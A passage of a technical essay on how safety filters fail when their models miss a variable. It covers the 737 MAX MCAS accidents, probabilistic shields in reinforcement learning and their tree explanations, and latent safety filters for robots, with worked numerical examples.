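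On 29 October 2018 a MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air took off from Jakarta with a left vane that read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft had two flight control computers, which took turns controlling its pitch. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, each could access the other's data but was not allowed to use them, so on this flight MCAS could use only the faulty left vane. The vane also fed the captain's side of the cockpit:

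automatic trim ← left vane → captain's airspeed, altitude and stall warning.

The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct the air-pressure readings from which they calculate airspeed and altitude, so a bad vane can produce wrong values for both, as Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains. On this flight, the bad vane also set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column loudly to warn of a stall. The captain had a stall warning and a system, MCAS, that kept pushing the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall. Both relied on the same vane, so they were not independent evidence of a stall, even though they seemed to confirm each other. The aircraft hit the sea less than twelve minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another bad reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, and all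 157 people on board died.

The Lion Air cockpit also contained correct information. The right vane, the first officer's instruments and a set of standby instruments were all working. Alerts showed that the airspeeds and altitudes on the two sides disagreed. The same aircraft had flown with the same faulty vane the day before. The captain on that flight compared his instruments with the others, concluded that his own were wrong and handed control to the first officer. The crew eventually switched off the electric trim and reached their destination. The crew of the fatal flight had to work out which displays to trust while the stick shaker rattled and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

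Boeing had intended every MAX to warn the pilots when the two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed, but a software error made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not bought. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, since it only informed the pilots, and Boeing has said that it was not essential to flying the aircraft. But according to Indonesia's investigators, cited in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the crew could not document the miscalibrated sensor without it. The alert might therefore have been most useful on the previous day's flight, by directing mechanics to the vane before the aircraft took off again.

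### Pilots as the second check

In its safety assessment, Boeing relied on pilots to correct an unwanted activation of MCAS and classified the hazard as "Major", two steps below "Catastrophic". A graver classification would have required a more rigorous analysis of the failures that could cause it. In a case study of the Lion Air accident, Albright (2019), a pilot, notes that Boeing assumed crews would treat an MCAS malfunction like malfunctions they already knew, such as a runaway trim motor. The procedure for that included switching off the electric trim.

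The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this assumption in the simulator by activating MCAS without reproducing the faulty vane that might trigger it. The test pilots therefore faced unwanted tail movement, but not the stick shaker, false airspeed and conflicting alerts that the vane would also cause. In terms of false agreement, the assessment treated MCAS and the pilots as two checks with separate errors, although a faulty vane would make MCAS act wrongly and make the pilots more likely to misread the situation.

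Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS before the first crash, which partly explains the Lion Air crew's difficulties. Before the second crash, Boeing and the regulators reminded crews of the trim procedure. Knowing about the system helped the Ethiopian crew identify the problem and switch off the electric trim, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail's manual wheel. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

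A single vane does not fully account for both accidents. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors. Reliance on one sensor is one of them, and others concern maintenance and the crew's performance. But the single vane explains why a fault in one small part could affect the automatic system, the instruments and the pilots' judgement at the same time.

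### The redesign

As its first remedy, Boeing announced in a statement carried by World of Aviation that MCAS would compare readings from both of the aircraft's existing vanes before activating, and would stay off if they disagreed. This comparison can reveal that something is wrong but not which vane is right, and it fails if both have the same fault.

A further redesign addresses the first of these problems with five software monitors, written by Boeing's engineers, that compare each vane's behavior with that of a working vane. For example, the vanes should briefly swing to a high value as the nose lifts at takeoff, then return to near zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed. Another monitor checks for signs of a bird strike, which can push a vane to a very high reading and cut off its anti-ice current. The current is useful evidence because it does not depend on the angle the vane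 reports.

If a monitor finds a fault, it blocks the data or substitutes a default value to keep the error from spreading to other systems. The pilots also see "AOA FAIL" and which vane is faulty. The protection and the display still share a source, since the same monitor blocks the vane's data and triggers the message, but the monitor can now test the vane against other information about the flight.

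Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records for angle-of-attack sensor failures and concluded that the monitors would have caught every one. This is strong evidence that the monitors catch the kinds of failure that have already occurred, but it comes from the manufacturer and cannot cover kinds nobody has seen yet. Boeing has added a switch that lets pilots silence the stick shaker in case a faulty reading gets past the monitors.

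Most of the existing fleet has yet to receive the new system. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* reported that a US law of December 2022 tied the upgrade deadlines to the approval of the MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, and required Boeing to pay for the upgrades. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026), newly built MAX aircraft will need the upgraded design from 20 October 2027 to receive a US airworthiness certificate. Those already in service on the US register have until 20 October 2029. Until their owners install the upgrade, MCAS on these aircraft relies on the comparison between the two vanes.

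## Shields explained from the model that built them

The Therac-25's console and the captain's instruments on the 737 MAX each shared a single signal with an automatic system. A safeguard and its explanation can also share an entire model of their environment, as they do with shields. Shields are safety filters that engineers compute in advance from an explicit model, and they list the allowed actions for each state. Rieder and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) explain a shield using the same model that produced it. Every step of their method is explicit, so one can find the exact point at which an error in the model stops being visible in the explanation.

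Researchers mostly use shields in reinforcement learning, where a software agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent that learns this way will sometimes try something dangerous, so the shield gives it a list of permitted actions to choose from before each step.

### From a model to a list of allowed actions

The method needs a Markov decision process (MDP) and a safety specification. The MDP consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, and a transition function P(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each state is a list of feature values, such as the robot's speed and its distance from the shelf. The probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, so anything else that varies and affects the outcome has to be part of the state. The safety specification is written in temporal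 logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the robot never touches a shelf".

From these, software calculates risks. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the risk of a state is the lowest probability of violating the specification within h steps that any policy can achieve:

risk(s, h) = min over all policies of P(violation within h steps, starting from s).

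The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1), summed over all s′.

The designer sets a threshold ε, and an action counts as safe if its risk is at most ε. Rieder and colleagues then sort the states into four categories:

| State | Risks according to the model | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
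| Safe | Every action is at or below ε | All actions |
| Critical | Some actions are at or below ε, others above | Only the actions at or below ε |
| Dangerous | Every action is above ε, but no violation has occurred yet | Only the least risky action |
| Unsafe | The specification is already violated | Nothing |

The risk of an action is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but it may not. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent can take a small permitted risk at every step and still exceed the limit over the whole journey. If 20 steps each added an independent risk of 1%, the total would be about 18%. A reader who took the figure for one action as the risk of the journey would badly underestimate it, even if the model were perfect.

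### Three levels of explanation

The finished shield is a lookup table, which had 232,216 entries in one of the paper's highway experiments. Rieder and colleagues replace the table with three kinds of much smaller trees.

The Level 1 tree classifies states through a series of tests on their features, such as whether an obstacle is less than 10 metres away. Each path ends in one of the four categories. The Level 2 tree covers the states at the end of one such path and shows which actions the shield allows there. It exists only for critical and dangerous states, because in a safe state the shield allows every action.

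Level 3 shows the possible consequences of an action that the model rates as unsafe. The software assumes that the agent takes this action once and then always takes the safest action available. It collects the most probable paths to a violation until their probabilities add up to more than ε, and merges them into a tree.

The paper illustrates all three levels with an agent at position 3 and an object at position 7. According to Level 1, the state is critical because the object is between 3 and 10 metres away. According to Level 2, only braking is safe because the distance is less than 5 metres. Level 3 shows that keeping speed would take the agent to position 5, where even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

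The first two trees are exact. For every state they cover, they give the same category or list of actions as the shield. They are therefore faithful by construction, whereas many other methods only approximate the model they explain. This faithfulness does not guarantee that the model is right.

### The shield on a wet floor

Suppose the warehouse robot has a shield with a threshold of 5%, and its MDP has no feature for water on the floor. The robot is approaching a shelf. According to the model, keeping its speed leads with 90% probability to a state with a remaining risk of 0.5%, and with 10% probability to a state closer to the shelf with a remaining risk of 5.5%. The risk of "keep speed" is

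0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%.

On a wet floor, the robot is as likely as not to end up in the closer state, and braking works less well from both. The true risk is then

0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 32% = 20%.

With similar invented figures for two other actions, the shield's decisions look like this:

| Action | Risk in the model | Shield's decision | True risk on the wet floor | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
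| Brake | 0.2% | Allow | 3% | Allow |
| Keep speed | 1% | Allow | 20% | Block |
| Accelerate | 12% | Block | 45% | Block |

The Level 1 tree classifies the state as critical because one action is above the threshold. This happens to be the right category for the wet floor too. The Level 2 tree shows that the shield allows the robot to brake or keep its speed at this distance. That describes the shield accurately, but relying on it on the wet floor would be dangerous. There is no Level 3 tree for keeping speed, because the model rates that action as safe. An operator could get one for accelerating, but its list of possible collisions might strengthen the impression that the shield accounts for every danger.

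If the model had contained the wet-floor probabilities, the missing tree could have been very short. The path on which the robot slides closer and then fails to stop has a probability of 0.5 × 32% = 16%. That exceeds 5%, so this path alone would have shown why the action was unsafe.

The method therefore gives its most detailed evidence for the less harmful kind of error. If the model overestimates a risk, the shield blocks the action, and the operator can see the predicted path to an accident and object that the robot never slides like that. The operator sees no such path when the model underestimates the risk enough for the shield to allow the action.

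Engineers could extend Level 3 to allowed actions, but they would need a new rule for when to stop collecting paths, because the probabilities of the paths for an allowed action never add up to more than ε. The resulting tree would show a 10% chance of ending up closer to the shelf, and someone who had seen the puddle could dispute that figure.

### Inaccurate models in the experiments

This problem occurred in the simulated highway experiments. The agent drove a car among other vehicles, and the shield had to keep a distance of 20 metres with a threshold of zero, meaning it should allow no risk. In the most complex scenario, with three lanes and variable speed, the agent still had a few crashes while training with the shield. Rieder and colleagues attribute these to a world model that was not completely accurate. They don't report what the trees showed before the crashes. But with a threshold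 of zero, the shield must have allowed an action that the model wrongly rated as free of risk, and an exact tree would have presented that action as safe.

The same scenario shows how easily a model can lack a variable. In the simulator, the car's speed after changing lanes or doing nothing also depends on its previous action. Rieder and colleagues had to add the previous action to the state to model this precisely. They could do so because they knew how the simulator worked, but someone modeling a warehouse has no source code to consult.

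Another experiment is close to comparing a dry floor with a wet one. An aircraft taxis along a centre line, steering in steps of 5 degrees, and must keep its heading within 20 degrees of the line's direction. In a second version, the ground is slippery, and each turn has a 10% chance of changing the heading by 10 degrees instead of 5. Rieder and colleagues computed a shield and trees for each version.

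In the tree for normal ground, an aircraft with a heading error of up to 12 degrees is in a safe state if it is far enough from the permitted edge. In the tree for slippery ground, the limit is 7 degrees, so an aircraft that is 10 degrees off is safe only in the first tree. If it turns 5 degrees further from the line, it is 15 degrees off on normal ground but may reach 20 on slippery ground.

Both trees test the heading, the distance from the centre line and the distance to the edge. They don't test how slippery the ground is, because slipperiness is part of the transition probabilities, not the state. A pilot using the first tree on slippery ground would get a clear and faithful explanation with the wrong limit, and could discover the error only by already knowing roughly what the limit should be.

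Rieder and colleagues did not run a user study, but list one as future work. They measure explainability by the number of nodes in a tree. The method does well by this measure, reducing the 232,216 entries of the largest highway shield to a Level 1 tree of 57 nodes and Level 2 trees that average about 45. Small trees are probably easier to read, but a tree for the wrong ground can be just as small. The trees for normal ground were simpler than those for slippery ground, which needed finer distinctions.

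### Learning the probabilities from data

Designers rarely know the transition probabilities and often have to estimate them. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) tested shields built on the single best estimate of each probability. With small to moderate amounts of data, these shields frequently failed to meet the required safety level, even though the agents often earned high rewards.

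To fix this, they replace each estimate with a range that contains the true value with high confidence, and compute the shield for the worst case within those ranges. In three simulated environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, the new shields met the safety requirement. With little data they were overcautious, and sometimes the ranges were too wide to build a shield.

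This would help the warehouse robot if the engineers had too few measurements. Suppose they test "keep speed" 50 times on a dry floor and record one collision. The estimated risk is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 11%, so a cautious shield with a 5% threshold would block the action. After 1,000 tests with ten collisions, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the shield would allow it. The 20% risk on a wet floor is far outside both intervals. The guarantee assumes that the samples come from the environment in which the robot will work, so more tests on dry floors only narrow the interval around a figure that does not apply to wet ones.

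Collecting better samples can be dangerous. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents that have no simulator and must learn the probabilities in the real environment. Such an agent may have to take more risks to find out which actions are risky. To collect samples of the robot on wet floors, someone would have to think of testing it there and then allow it to slip.

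A simulator avoids the danger, but it is one more thing that the shield and its tests share. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, built a shield that keeps a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians in a car park. The shield's model describes the car only by its position and speed. Its transition probabilities come from a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a particular vehicle, on the assumption that changes in speed depend mainly on the pedals and the current speed.

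Cano Córdoba checked this assumption and found strong correlations, but the data came from the same digital twin. The check is good evidence that the simple model resembles the detailed one, but it can't establish that either resembles a real car on wet asphalt. The shield worked well within the simulation, cutting the share of time the automatic emergency brake was active from 19% to 8% over 20 arrangements of pedestrians.

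The thesis also discusses what happens when the world departs from the model of a deterministic shield, which works without probabilities. The car may then enter a state that the model treats as unreachable, where the shield's behaviour is undefined. This gap is serious, but engineers could at least program an alarm for it. The wet floor would not trigger such an alarm, because the model already contains every state the robot slides into and only gives these states too low a probability.

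### What readers can find in a tree

The best argument for these explanations is that they let a knowledgeable person see and dispute some of a model's assumptions. If a tree classified the robot's state as safe whenever the shelf was at least half a metre away, a warehouse worker who had seen the robot take a full metre to stop would know something was wrong. Similarly, doctors noticed that a readable model treated asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia. A lookup table with thousands of entries doesn't allow this, and neither does a learned model whose internal states nobody can read.

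Some errors can be detected without any knowledge of the world because they are contradictions. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that explains why no shield can satisfy a given specification. In its example, the environment determines a whole number x and the shield chooses a whole number y. One rule requires y to be greater than 1 in the step after any x below 2. The other requires y to be less than x whenever x is 2 or more. The method finds a short counterexample in which x is first 1 and then 2. In the second step, y would have to be greater than 1 and less than 2, which is impossible for a whole number. Anyone can check this explanation by hand, and it exposes a real mistake by the designer.

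A wrong probability is harder to find, since it appears in the first two trees only as a shifted limit, such as the 12 degrees for the aircraft. A sensor error is even harder to find. If a camera system mistakes a person for a shadow, the tree correctly follows the branch for an empty aisle. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

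A variable missing from the model is also missing from the trees. Designers leave out many variables on purpose, because the calculation becomes unmanageable if the model is too large. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends dropping features that are irrelevant to safety, and gives temperature as a possible example for a delivery drone. That is reasonable on most days, but in cold, damp air ice can form on a drone's propellers, and trees built from a model without temperature cannot include it as a factor.

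People are also poor at noticing such gaps. In the 1978 study *Fault trees sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*, participants estimated how often various faults keep a car from starting. They used a fault tree with a branch for each group of causes and one for "all other problems". Some saw a tree with three major branches removed. Participants were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) describes the same effect, in which people do not move the full probability of the removed branches to "all other", and tests three possible reasons for it.

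These studies are about estimating the causes of faults, so their findings may not apply exactly to people reading a shield's explanation. But the shield's trees are probably less helpful here, because they put every state in a definite category and have no branch for "all other problems". The designers could easily add a note beside the tree that the model does not include the condition of the floor, but only if they knew they had left it out.

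### Explanations from an agent's own world model

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, ran an experiment to test whether people can use a model-based explanation to find out what went wrong. Their agents had learned a world model through trial and error. The researchers added a reverse model that predicts from a later state what the earlier one should have been. When a user wanted the agent to act differently, the two models together generated a counterfactual explanation, an image of the surroundings in which the agent would have preferred the other action.

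The 70 participants watched videos of an agent trying to make coffee in a simple computer game with fictional recipes. The agent had trained in a fixed kitchen, and it failed in each of four scenarios after the researchers moved, blocked or removed an object. All participants also saw four snapshots from each video. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent had expected. Participants had to pick the object and what had happened to it from two lists of four, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

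64.9% of answers were correct with the generated images, compared with 26.5% without them. The difference was significant in every scenario. Participants with the images also reported less mental effort and did not take noticeably longer. The hardest scenario was the removal of an object the recipe didn't need, where 27% were right with the images and 3% without.

This is good evidence that the explanations helped people understand what the agent had expected. But participants did not have to judge from the explanations alone whether those expectations were right, because they knew the agent was failing and could compare the generated images with snapshots of the actual kitchen. The operator of the warehouse robot has neither kind of information if the robot has not yet hit anything and the shield is the only source of information about the aisle. The experiment therefore better supports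 showing a model's expectations next to an independent view of the world than showing them on their own.

Participants who saw the images also reported more trust, even though the agent failed in all four scenarios. The survey cannot fully separate trust in the agent from trust in the images, and at least one question referred to "the tool". The higher trust may have been reasonable if participants were rating the images, which had helped them. But if they were rating the agent, they trusted it more even though it performed no better.

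Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse model learns from the same data as the agent's world model. This lets it give insights into the agent's expectations that an outside explainer could hardly match. But the quality of its explanations also depends on how well the agent and its world model were trained, and the images it generates stay within what they encountered in training. If the warehouse robot had trained only on dry floors and an operator asked what would have made it brake, the reverse model would probably generate an image of a closer shelf, not of a puddle.

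## Learned world models that miss the danger

To compute a shield from an explicit model, engineers first have to choose the features that describe each state. Speed and distance are easy to choose, but hardly anyone could write down the conditions under which an open bag of sweets is about to spill. For such tasks, engineers train neural networks on camera images to learn a description of the state and how it changes. The learned description is called the latent state, and a safety filter that uses it is called a latent safety filter.

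### How a latent safety filter works

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built such a filter for a robot arm that handles an open bag of Skittles. An encoder turns the observation o into a latent state z. A transition model (the latent dynamics) predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action a. A failure classifier ℓ(z) is negative if z looks like a failure, in this case Skittles on the table. The researchers labelled the training images by hand, so they didn't have to define a spill in terms of positions and forces.

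The classifier only recognizes a spill that has already happened. To find the states in which a spill has become unavoidable, the filter uses a safety value:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }.

V(z) is the worst margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as it can from now on. Suppose the arm has just jerked the bag upwards. Nothing has spilled yet, so ℓ(z) might be 0.8. But if even the best next action leads to a state with a value of −0.3, V(z) is −0.3, and the filter should have stepped in earlier. The latent state is far too large for an exact solution, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V with reinforcement learning, using transitions the world model predicts instead of real ones.

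At each step the filter predicts the state z′ that the proposed action would lead to and applies a simple rule:

- If V(z′) is above a threshold ε, the robot carries out the proposed action.
- Otherwise it carries out the fallback action, which is the one with the highest predicted safety value.

The method works well when the training data cover the task. In a simulated driving task with a known exact solution, a filter that received only images and the car's heading kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for a filter trained on the car's true position. In another simulation, where a robot had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours, the filter cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%.

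Nakamura and colleagues say the filter can only be guaranteed to avoid failures in the robot's "representation of the world". When they removed right turns from the car's training data, the filter rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. This made the filter too cautious. As with shields, an operator would notice too much caution more easily than too little.

The latent state in the Skittles experiment consisted of 98,304 numbers, which nobody can read. Developers can train a decoder to turn such numbers back into an image, so one natural way to explain a decision is to show a picture of what the model predicts. The picture can be sharp and plausible but still lack whatever the encoder discarded.

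### A hidden variable that grows

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows how badly a learned world model can miss a danger, using a system of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The encoder keeps x₁ and discards x₂, so its output is z = x₁. For example, x₁ could represent a robot's position and x₂ the excess heat in a faulty battery, which generates more heat but does not affect how the robot moves.

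Suppose the robot stands still at x₁ = 0 and the hidden number grows at a rate of 1, so that dx₂/dt = x₂. True safety is h = 1 − x₁ − x₂, where x₂ has a weight of 1, and the robot is safe as long as h is not negative. If x₂ starts at 0.1, it grows as 0.1eᵗ, and

h(t) = 1 − 0.1eᵗ.

This reaches zero when eᵗ = 10, at t = ln 10 ≈ 2.3. A filter that calculates safety from the latent state as 1 − z would give these figures:

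| Time | Latent state z | Safety according to the filter | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 2.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1.01 |

In a second run, x₂ starts at exactly zero and stays there, so the robot is always safe. The latent state and the inputs are the same in both runs. The latent dynamics are exactly right, because they predict that z changes only when the robot receives a command to move. Comparing the model's predictions with the encoder's output would show no error.

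Mootz and colleagues conclude that no function of the present and past latent states and inputs can distinguish the dangerous run from the safe one. The proof takes one line, since these states and inputs are the same in both runs, so any function of them gives the same output. A larger network or a longer memory would not help.

The paper is about safety certificates and monitors, but one can infer the same for explanations. An explanation computed only from latent states and inputs must be identical in the two runs, whether it is a sentence, a list of influential features or a decoded picture. It can also be faithful, since "Safe, because the margin is 1" accurately describes what the filter calculated. As in the wet floor example, reading it should not change anyone's confidence in the filter. The inference does not extend to explanations that also use the raw camera image or a separate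 thermometer.

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that a standard training method can reward an encoder that, like this one, discards the number that matters. The method trains an encoder and a predictor together so that the predicted next latent state matches the encoded one, and adds a term that keeps the encoder from giving every image the same latent state. Both parts of this objective can reach their minimum while the encoder discards every unstable mode, meaning every direction in which a small deviation grows by itself, like the lean of a falling pole. This can happen because the objective rewards the encoder for keeping things that are predictable and varied, and the stable part of a system can be both.

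The proof shows only that this can happen in some linear systems with suitable data, but it also happened in training on a small artificial system and a simplified model of a cart balancing a pole. In both cases, the encoders learned a badly misaligned version of the unstable direction, and controllers based on them failed to stabilize the system.

Toso and colleagues propose an additional training task that requires the model to reconstruct the robot's actions from the first and last latent states of a sequence. If the model does this perfectly, the encoder cannot have discarded anything that the actions can change during the sequence. This protects information about a tipping pole, but not about a hazard that the robot's actions do not change, such as a puddle.

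### When a safety margin is enough

The failure in the example is impossible to guard against because the hidden number leaves no trace in the latent state, it grows without limit, and the harm grows with it. Mootz and colleagues show what changes if one of these conditions does not hold.

If the harm levels off, a filter can be designed for the worst case. For example, if the hidden number can never reduce safety by more than 0.5, keeping x₁ at or below 0.5 is safe whatever value the hidden number takes.

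If the hidden number x₂ slightly affects how the latent state z moves, a monitor can recover it. For example, if dz/dt = u + cx₂, where u is the input, then x₂ = (dz/dt − u)/c. But when c is small, a small error in measuring dz/dt causes a large error in the estimate of x₂. With c = 0.01, a measurement error of 0.01 puts the estimate off by 1, which is as large as the entire safety margin in the example.

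If the hidden number tends to die down, it stays within a limited range, and a fixed margin can cover it. Let φ(z) be the filter's safety figure, and let D(z) be the "fiber defect". This is the largest amount by which true safety can fall below that of a chosen reference state among all the reachable states that share the latent state z. As long as φ does not overstate safety at the reference states, and the filter starts and stays within the limits its model allows,

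true safety ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄).

Here γ is the largest error in the predicted motion of the latent state, L is how steeply φ changes with z, α sets how quickly the filter lets φ approach its limit, and D̄ is the largest possible fiber defect. The first term in the brackets accounts for the world model's prediction errors and the second for information the encoder leaves out, so better predictions shrink only the first term.

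In a numerical example from the paper, the robot stays at x₁ = 0.5, and the hidden number has a weight of 0.5 and starts no higher than 0.8. If the hidden number dies down at a rate of 0.8, it never exceeds 0.8, so D is 0.4 and true safety never falls below 0.1. At a rate of 0.5, the hidden number climbs towards 1 and true safety falls towards zero. At a rate of 0.25, true safety would approach −0.5. In all three cases, the filter's figure is 0.5 and the model's error is zero. An engineer who knows D̄ can set the filter to keep a correspondingly larger margin, but finding D̄ requires access to the true states.

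Mootz and colleagues also tested encoders on a simulated cart that balances a pole and must not leave its track. With an encoder that kept only the pole's angle and its rate of change, two runs had identical latent histories. The cart left the track after 9.0 seconds in one run and left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds in the other.

They then trained 30 pairs of encoders, identical except that one in each pair was also trained to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. This extra task reduced the median estimate of the fiber defect from 0.80 to 0.03. The average prediction error was, if anything, slightly higher with the extra task, so an engineer who chose encoders by prediction error might have picked the wrong ones. With these estimates, the bound left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra task and for none of the 29 valid ones without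 it.

But 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track in the tests, so the difference is in how much safety one can argue for, not in how often carts left the track. The encoders also received the true physical state as input, whereas a camera image may not contain the necessary information.

### Melting wax and pouring rice

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) produced this problem on real robots. In one task, an arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. A filter that used only a colour camera failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, it lifted the pan in time in every trial.

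The colour-camera filter intervened, sometimes well before the wax was too hot, but its fallback action usually left the pan on the hotplate. In one recording where lifting the pan was safe, the models with and without infrared both predicted how the scene would change visually, but the colour-only model wrongly predicted that lifting would lead to a safety violation. An operator looking only at the predicted colour images would probably have found nothing wrong with them.

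Kim and colleagues estimated how much each camera's encoded images reduced uncertainty about the safety label. Colour images removed 22% of the uncertainty, and infrared images removed 80%. Ordinary accuracy made the colour camera look much better, because a simple classifier using its encoded images was right 87% of the time. That fell to 63% when the safe and unsafe classes counted equally.

A third filter saw only colour images in use, but its world model also had to reconstruct infrared images during training. This filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at much more variable temperatures. The colour images still contained little information about the temperature, an estimated 15%. The extra training had apparently taught the model that lifting the pan helps, but it could not supply the current temperature. Explanations from such a model would be particularly tricky, because it can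 generate an infrared picture of the pan that is a guess from a colour image, and an operator could easily mistake that picture for a measurement.

In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The colour camera could show a spill once rice was on the plate, but it could not show what was in the bottle. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap. The wax task had an estimation gap, where the camera could not reliably show even a current violation. In 50 trials with a filled bottle, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. With a model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once.

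The researchers then used recorded spills to adjust each filter's threshold so that it would wrongly accept about 12% of such movements. The colour-only filter then blocked any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, and the filter with touch blocked those at 24% or more. With a filled bottle, each filter let the robot spill in 14% of trials. With an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, the colour-only filter allowed pouring in 18% of trials and the filter with touch in 60%.

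Calibration made the colour-only filter safer, mainly by making it block nearly everything. The filter allowed pouring about equally often with a full bottle and an empty one, as expected, since it could not distinguish them. The researchers could diagnose both problems because they had designed the tasks around a hidden quantity and had a sensor to measure it. They acknowledge that such gaps are harder to identify in more complex environments.

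### Disagreement among predictors

One can also try to make the filter detect when its world model is unreliable, instead of adding a sensor. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) does this with a method called UNISafe. In one example, a simulated car was heading into an area missing from the training data, and the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. The predicted state looked normal, and only the step that led to it was strange.

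UNISafe therefore judges the step. The researchers first train a world model and freeze it. They use its encoder to convert the training data into sequences of latent states and actions, then train an ensemble of five or ten further networks to predict each next latent state. The networks start from different random weights, so they tend to agree on steps that resemble the training data and to disagree on others. Each network also predicts how much random variation to expect, and the uncertainty score u subtracts this from the ensemble's total uncertainty:

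u = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

The researchers use familiar data to set a threshold that most familiar steps stay below. The filter treats any step above the threshold as a failure, as it does a toppled block, so the safety value steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers.

This helps with some gaps in the training data. In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent safety filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe was active 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1%. UNISafe also reduced failures when the researchers replayed 50 sequences of movements that had brought down a real Jenga tower.

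But the ensemble learns from the outputs of the same encoder that the filter uses. If that encoder discards the growing number in the example by Mootz and colleagues, every network in the ensemble receives a latent state that never changes without an input. The networks can all predict this state perfectly, so their predictions agree. Their disagreement is a function of the latent state and the action, so the impossibility result also applies to it. Seo and colleagues themselves warn that predictions can be wrong even for familiar steps, and that a separate ensemble may not capture the world model's true uncertainty.

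Even when the encoder keeps the relevant information, disagreement within a world model's ensemble can fail to track prediction error. In four simulated control tasks, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, had a common type of latent world model predict 50 steps ahead without new images. They compared the predicted body positions with those the simulator produced for the same actions. From unfamiliar starting states, the ensemble's disagreement began high but soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the position error kept growing.

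This likely happens because the predictions drift towards situations that were common in training, where the ensemble agrees. Berger and colleagues infer this from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, which they present only as observations. The evidence that uncertainty falls while error grows is stronger, because they measured both directly. The world models also systematically predicted higher rewards than the robots received. An operator who asked such a model for a video of the next few seconds, together with its uncertainty, might see an unfamiliar situation turn into an ordinary one while the stated uncertainty went down.

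### Comparing predictions with new images

UNISafe was one of the filters that let the car crash in the slippery zone of Cao and Bansal's simulation. Its disagreement score stayed below the threshold throughout, and a map of the score showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone. Cao and Bansal built their own filter around the gap between the model's prediction and the next image, a signal that did react in the zone.

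At each step, the filter measures the prediction error e = ‖z − ẑ‖, the distance between the latent state z inferred from the new observation and the earlier prediction ẑ. It uses recent errors to set a radius q around the next prediction, then decides whether to intervene based on the lowest safety value among the latent states within that radius. The filter behaves almost like an ordinary one when recent errors are small, and becomes more cautious as they grow and widen the radius.

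A simple feedback rule keeps the radius up to date. The filter stores a number αₜ, the share of past errors that it currently allows to lie outside the radius, and updates it after each observation:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

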